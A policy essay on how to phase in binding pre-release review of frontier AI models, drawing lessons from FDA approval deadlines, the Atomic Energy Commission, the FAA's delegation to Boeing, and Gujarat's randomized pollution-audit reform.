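In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, the drugs approved at other times were a small and possibly unusual comparison group. Carpenter revised the analysis that summer and still found the link.

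Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later did a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals had not bunched like this before Congress introduced the deadlines.

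The study then compared what happened to 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It treated a drug as rushed if the FDA approved it in the last two months before the review deadline. The comparison accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds for a rushed drug, compared with other drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **New warning of serious risk on the label** | 3.27 times as high | Yes |
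| **Withdrawal for safety reasons** | 6.92 times as high | Yes |
| **Company stops selling a dosage form** | 1.54 times as high | No |

Odds differ from probabilities. For example, if companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs (an invented figure), odds of withdrawal 6.92 times as high would mean they withdrew about 12% of the rushed ones.

Carpenter and colleagues also used records of the FDA's advisory committees to look for a cause. They suggest that deadlines cut short the final stage of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. So the FDA may have been right to approve some of these drugs but wrong about the warnings. An AI reviewer would probably also wait until the end to settle the conditions of release, such as which safeguards a lab must keep in place and which customers may have the full model.

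Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the main result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 data contain clear errors and the analysis leaves out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and including more of those explanations, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, was defending his own agency's decisions, but Carpenter was also defending his own research.

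Separate research suggests that rushing does harm. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. About 20% of approvals came in the December surge, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), although December is only about 8% of the year. These deadlines are informal and have no fees attached, so these findings don't settle the argument about the FDA's formal deadlines, but they make it more plausible that hurried reviewers miss things.

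A legislature that gave AI reviewers 30 days could therefore expect many decisions near day 30. It would have less reason to expect those decisions to be worse. Evaluators can run some AI tests in hours, but they would have far less time to follow up a strange result than FDA reviewers, whose shortest deadline was six months.

The American AI Security Act would also give the NSA different incentives from the FDA's. An FDA reviewer who ran out of time could let the deadline pass, which put some of the agency's money at risk but kept the drug off the market. Under the Act, a model would go on sale if the NSA missed the deadline. The NSA would therefore have no need to rush an approval, but it could avoid a difficult decision by not finishing the review.

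### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had little to fear from a company that withheld information. Congress created it in 1946 to run the government's nuclear work, and only the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a commercial nuclear industry possible. According to the NRC's *History*, that law made the commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commission tried to protect the public without imposing rules strict enough to stop the industry from growing.

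In practice, the Atomic Energy Commission put its military and promotional work first. An earlier history by the NRC, the agency that took over reactor safety, calls regulation and promotion "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". According to that history, combining them gradually damaged the commission's credibility and undermined public confidence in its safety programme.

The AEC tried a smaller reform in 1961, when it moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and had their director report directly to the commissioners. But the same commissioners were still responsible for promoting nuclear power. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment were too weak. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should regulate and promote it.

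On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in an official history. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Both opened on 19 January 1975.

After the split, the people who judged reactors no longer had to promote them. But the NRC took over the old commission's licensing work and concentrated on many of the same safety issues. Separating the two jobs did not make reactors safe by itself, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

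The AEC case is a problem for the proposal to give an AI body binding power once it no longer needs the labs. The commission would have passed that test in 1954, when there was hardly an industry for it to depend on. It was still lenient, because the government wanted nuclear power to succeed. The US government also wants American AI companies to succeed, and several of the current bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. A test of independence would have to cover the agency's other duties as well as its access, money and staff.

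### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The FAA can keep an aircraft out of passenger service by refusing to certify it. But it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs. Boeing, for example, pays its employees who do this work, although they are supposed to act for the FAA while doing it.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a much older aircraft, with new flight-control software called MCAS. Partly because of that software, two of the planes crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reports.

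A February 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. However, the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA missed the flaws in 2015 and 2016. It had the power to refuse the plane then, but did not know enough to have a reason to.

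AI developers also add new features to existing models, and a reviewer could easily treat the result as a small update. The American AI Security Act requires a second review of any substantially modified version, but if the developer decided what counts as substantial, the reviewer might never see a change like MCAS.

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, called Boeing's ability to put such a flawed aircraft into service "a fundamental indictment" of the certification process (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2021).

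The law did not end delegation. By February 2021 the FAA had fixed many of the deficiencies identified in the inspector general's audit, AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports. But the inspector general still found it unclear whether the agency could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing, and made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all. The agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The law was only two months old, so it was too early to judge it.

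Nobody can say exactly when the FAA became too dependent on Boeing, and its system of delegating certification work has approved many aircraft that flew safely for decades. Delegation seems to work while the agency has enough engineers to check the delegated work. An AI body that borrowed technical staff from the labs, as CAISI has done, might also start with a sensible arrangement and later lose the ability to check the labs' work.

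### What the agencies suggest about timing

Of the three cases, only the FDA supports giving a gatekeeper power early with few qualifications. Congress gave the agency power when it was small and inexperienced, and it became the world's model for drug regulation. But Congress at first gave it only the power to object to new drugs, and didn't require it to approve every new drug until 24 years later. That order suits today's AI tests, which are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

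*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release, also combines early action with preparation. It lists three urgent priorities for anyone who wants such a system within a few years, and four more steps that governments should seriously pursue before they apply the rule to frontier models, though they needn't complete them all immediately.

None of the three histories shows what would have happened if Congress had waited. An advisory FDA might have built up the same expertise as medical science advanced, or it might have faded like the medical association's seal. The AEC and the FAA show only that expertise doesn't guarantee independence, and that checking for independence once at the start would miss later changes.

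Capacity can disappear quickly as well. The FDA cut about 3,500 positions in April 2025, more than one-sixth of its workforce, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. A division involved in monitoring drug safety lost at least three-quarters of its staff. Asterisk reports that the FDA's political leaders were also overruling staff decisions. If a law tied an AI body's power to its capacity, a president could begin to remove that power by firing the evaluators.

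AI changes too quickly for the FDA's slow improvement to be a good guide. At the 40 frontier releases a year in the earlier example, labs would release 960 models in 24 years, the time that passed between the two drug laws. Expertise also lasts longer in medicine. A reviewer who learned to read a randomised trial in 1965 could still use that skill in 1995, but an AI evaluator's best test may be useless within a year. An AI body would have to keep rebuilding its capacity, and it could become dependent on the labs again whenever their methods changed faster than its own.

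Congress can move faster than those 24 years suggest. It passed the 1962 reform about three months after a newspaper published Kelsey's story. That speed depended on the public knowing what had happened inside the FDA, but AI evaluators often need a lab's permission to tell the public what they found.

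## Can binding power be phased in as independence grows?

Congress gave the FDA its power over new drugs in two stages, 24 years apart, and hadn't planned the second when it passed the first. A law on AI evaluation could set out its stages in advance. It could also make the evaluation body more independent directly, by changing who pays evaluators and who chooses them. Labs, officials and the body itself would sometimes have reasons to delay a stage, so each stage needs a rule for what happens if they do.

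### Access before the power to block

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a way to phase in control over market access. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent testers later run the tests themselves, with access to the model and perhaps its weights. In time, regulators could decide whether to authorise the riskiest models. If they had doubts, they could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

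The early stages let evaluators practise on real models before their verdicts can stop a release. But a lab could formally comply while handing over records late or limiting the number of test runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a remedy from financial auditing, that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, and an arbitrator should settle any dispute. A lab that withheld its biology results would then get a worse report than one that disclosed mediocre results.

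Even so, a bad report might not stop the release, so a law that starts with access needs some emergency power alongside it.

### A gate for a few named dangers

The law could limit that emergency power to dangers it lists, such as help with biological weapons. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao wants any American review limited to clearly defined high-risk capabilities so that it doesn't gradually become general licensing. He notes that review before release in China also serves industrial strategy and political control.

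A narrow gate suits the strengths of current tests, and it needn't lead to a ban. The forum post *Safety standards* pairs each triggering condition with an obligation. In its example, a lab whose model could replicate itself would have to spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits, over a month, before deploying it.

How many models the narrow gate covered would depend on how the law defined each danger. If "cyberattack capability" included finding bugs in software, the gate would cover nearly every frontier model. Definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. If the list of dangers were too short, it could miss a new one, so Congress could let the body add a danger for six months while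 legislators decided whether to keep it.

A narrow gate also won't restrain officials if they can go around it. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) said that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The two well-documented cases from June don't establish a regular practice, but officials could still use export controls to get around the gate unless Congress limited those too.

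### Sending the decision to a judge

Congress could instead make the body persuade a judge before it stops a release, as Anthropic's draft bill would. A judge whom the president can't fire would check political misuse. Court review might also help the law survive a challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system for models would be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models, because its procedures would adequately protect developers. No court has tested that argument on a law restricting the release of AI models.

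The weakness is that the body would have to prove its case quickly, often with evidence that only the lab holds. Few judges could assess a dispute about test design, and many available expert witnesses would have worked with a lab.

The body could instead issue orders that take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless a judge extends them. US federal courts normally apply the same limit to restraining orders that a judge grants without hearing the other side. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence four days before it lifted them.

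### Who waits when a review is late

Under deemed approval, a model counts as cleared if the reviewer misses its deadline. In the earlier example, a body with two teams could properly review 23 of the year's 40 models. Deemed approval would let the other 17 go on sale unreviewed, including an average of 0.85 dangerous models a year. Without it, all 17 would have to wait, including about 16 safe ones.

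Labs could exploit the deadline by submitting several models in the same week, or by providing full access on day 25 of a 30-day review. The law could start the review period only when evaluators have everything they are entitled to. It would also have to limit the body to one extension, or the body could keep delaying the deadline by asking new questions. Deadlines may also make reviewers careless, although researchers dispute the evidence from the FDA.

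A missed deadline could also lead to a partial release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get new models first, and that any decision to block or release a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible. If the reviewer were late, the lab could earn some revenue by selling to those defenders, but it couldn't sell to the general public or publish the weights. Officials might treat a place on the trusted list as a favour, so the law would have to define who qualifies.

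### Triggers and expiry dates

A numerical test of independence would be clearer than Hassabis's condition that the process prove itself first. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* says frontier AI evaluators may find it hard to stay below those limits because they have so few possible clients. If five labs supplied a body's whole budget, at least one would supply 20% or more.

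If the body later lost its independence, it would be safer to leave its binding power in force and give it a year to fix the problem. Otherwise a lab or a president could remove that power by making the body dependent again.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) includes sunset clauses among its protections against a state that abuses its power over AI companies. A sunset clause would also force Congress to review a design it had chosen with little evidence. But 41 senators could usually let the power expire by blocking a renewal vote, and labs could demand concessions at every renewal, as drug companies can when Congress renews the FDA's fees.

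Congress could limit this problem by putting expiry dates only on the parts most likely to go out of date, such as the computing threshold and the list of dangers. It could also set an expiry date for the advisory stage. Opponents of the gate would then have to pass a law to stop it from starting, whereas under an ordinary deferred mandate they would only have to block a law.

### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

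There is good experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat that changing who chooses and pays auditors makes them more honest. Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could buy an audit for as little as $200. That was well below the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

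The scheme already had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new auditing system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old system paid their auditors 24,000 rupees on average.

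Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, these back-checks also determined auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings taken in back-checks were over it. The false reports clustered just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention.

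| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | About 5% |
| **Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it)** | 73% | 39% |
| **Back-check particle readings in the same range** | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

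The plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

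The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme readings. It cut off a plant's utilities or threatened to close it in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behaviour where an honest report could lead to a severe penalty.

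Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they hadn't randomised its introduction. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

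Gujarat later adopted the reform. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed fee and that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

So the regulator could shut a plant down long before it had reliable audits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. But it used the audits so little that manufacturers asked a court to scrap them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the regulator to act on the data, so that it "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a case study from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). Gujarat in effect began with an early mandate and took 19 years to fix it, and the fix worked partly because the regulator already had the power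 to act on what the auditors found.

### What changes with five labs

The payment rules would carry over to AI fairly easily. A lab that can't choose, pay or dismiss its evaluator has less to offer in return for a lenient report. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Forty basic audits a year would cost a common fund $12 million to $24 million. The regulator should be as suspicious of an offer to do a basic audit for $50,000 as Gujarat's regulator should have been of a $200 audit.

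Random assignment would be weaker in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. AI might have six qualified evaluators. If two had business ties to a lab, the draw would be among the other four, and the lab could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also take time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, but longer assignments give the evaluator and the lab more time to become friendly. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, though recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

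Back-checks are the hardest part of emissions auditing to copy for AI. An engineer can check an earlier reading by returning to the same chimney and measuring the same pollutant against a legal limit, but a second team evaluating an AI model may miss the same dangers as the first.

The researchers cite a theoretical solution in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes what the auditor is supposed to measure and sees whether the auditor reports the change. An AI body could have a lab hide a known flaw in a test copy of a model, then pay evaluators more if they found it. But checking 20% of 40 releases would give only eight checks a year, or little more than one per evaluator, so a bonus based on them would depend largely on luck. The body would need to plant many more flaws.

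### Secret tests, job moves and separate budgets

Random assignment wouldn't stop a lab from learning the questions. Evaluators could run held-out tests in a sealed computing environment, where the lab can't see the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The paper also suggests adding "canary" data to the tests, which can later reveal whether a model trained on them. This won't detect a lab that trained its model on very similar questions it wrote itself.

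Experts are scarce, so barring people who leave a lab from judging any lab for two years would exclude many of those who know how these models work. Barring them from judging only their former employer would exclude fewer, but they might be too hard on its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which recent lab employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. It notes that people who leave a private company may find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

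The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further and split the work into three parts with separate budgets. Only money from outside the industry could pay for safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Labs would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks. They could also lend engineers to build the tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, for its experience of classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

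With this split, a lab could pay for the computers without helping to decide what level of danger is acceptable. But tools limit what evaluators can find. If the shared software couldn't run week-long tasks, evaluators couldn't see what a model does on the sixth day. The labs could also stop paying for the tools, so under the proposal they would commit money and access together for several years, to prevent them from quietly withdrawing either. Public funders could still cut the budget for specifications. The proposal also calls for the body to acknowledge that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and to certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day.

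### A worked timetable

The table combines these devices in one invented law.

| Month | What begins | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Compulsory access, a levy on labs, and emergency orders for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | None |
| **6** | Random assignment of evaluators, paid from a common pool | None |
| **12** | Checks on independence every six months | None |
| **18 or later** | General gate, under which every frontier model needs clearance | Two checks in a row find that at least half the tests are held out and no lab supplies over a fifth of the budget |
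| **36** | Backstop, under which the body can hold any release for up to 60 days but issues no clearances | The general gate has not started |

The budget condition is easy to manipulate. Suppose the body spends $100 million a year, $40 million from the government and $60 million from the levy. The largest lab pays $18 million, or 18%, so the body passes. If that lab also donated $4 million of computing power, it would be supplying $22 million out of $104 million, or 21%, and the body would fail. A lab could therefore delay the gate by making donations. The government could also delay it by halving its contribution, because $18 million is 22.5% of an $80 million budget.

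Each of the other stages has similar weak points.

| Stage or condition | How a lab could game it | How the government could game it | How the body could game it | Default that would limit this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Provide a weaker model than the one it will sell | Decline to fine a favoured lab | Accept partial access to avoid a quarrel | The lab can't release a model until evaluators confirm that it is the one they tested |
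| **Emergency orders** | Withhold the evidence | Stretch "cyberattack" to punish a lab it dislikes | Avoid a difficult case | Orders lapse after 14 days without a judge's approval, and the body must explain any decision not to act on a serious finding |
| **Half the tests held out** | Train on leaked questions | Cut the budget for writing tests | Add easy secret tests to reach half | Each danger has its own count, leaked tests don't count, and outside experts check the difficulty |
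| **No lab over a fifth of the budget** | Donate money or computing power | Cut public funding | Leave free computing power out of its accounts | The body refuses gifts, values all computing power at market prices, and holds a year's spending in reserve |

The GAO, Congress's auditor, could carry out the checks and publish the figures without the president's permission. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't give executive power to the GAO's head, because Congress can remove him. A GAO report therefore might not be able to put the gate into effect by itself. The backstop avoids this problem because the law sets the date and nobody has to sign a certificate.

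The backstop lets the body delay releases without certifying that a model is safe, which avoids false reassurance. It also gives labs a reason to help the body become independent, because until the body passed the checks, labs would face possible delays and have no clearance to show customers or a court. This incentive wouldn't work on every lab, since one that cared little about clearances might prefer the backstop to the full gate.

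The ten-year model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how many fewer dangerous models a phased law would stop than an early mandate. Suppose emergency orders stop 25% of dangerous models in the first three years, compared with 30% for a dependent gate, and the backstop then works as well as a dependent gate. If the body became independent on time, the phased law would stop 5.65 dangerous models over ten years and the early mandate would stop 5.8. If the body stayed dependent, they would stop 2.85 and 3.0. A deferred mandate that never took effect would stop only 1.5.

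The phased law would let through 0.15 more dangerous models than a gate run by a body that still depends on the labs, but it would avoid many of the roughly 11 mistaken stops that such a gate would make in its first three years. The 0.15 figure assumes that emergency orders would stop 25% of dangerous models, which is a guess. If they stopped only 15%, the same as advice alone, the phased law would let through 0.45 more dangerous models than the gate.
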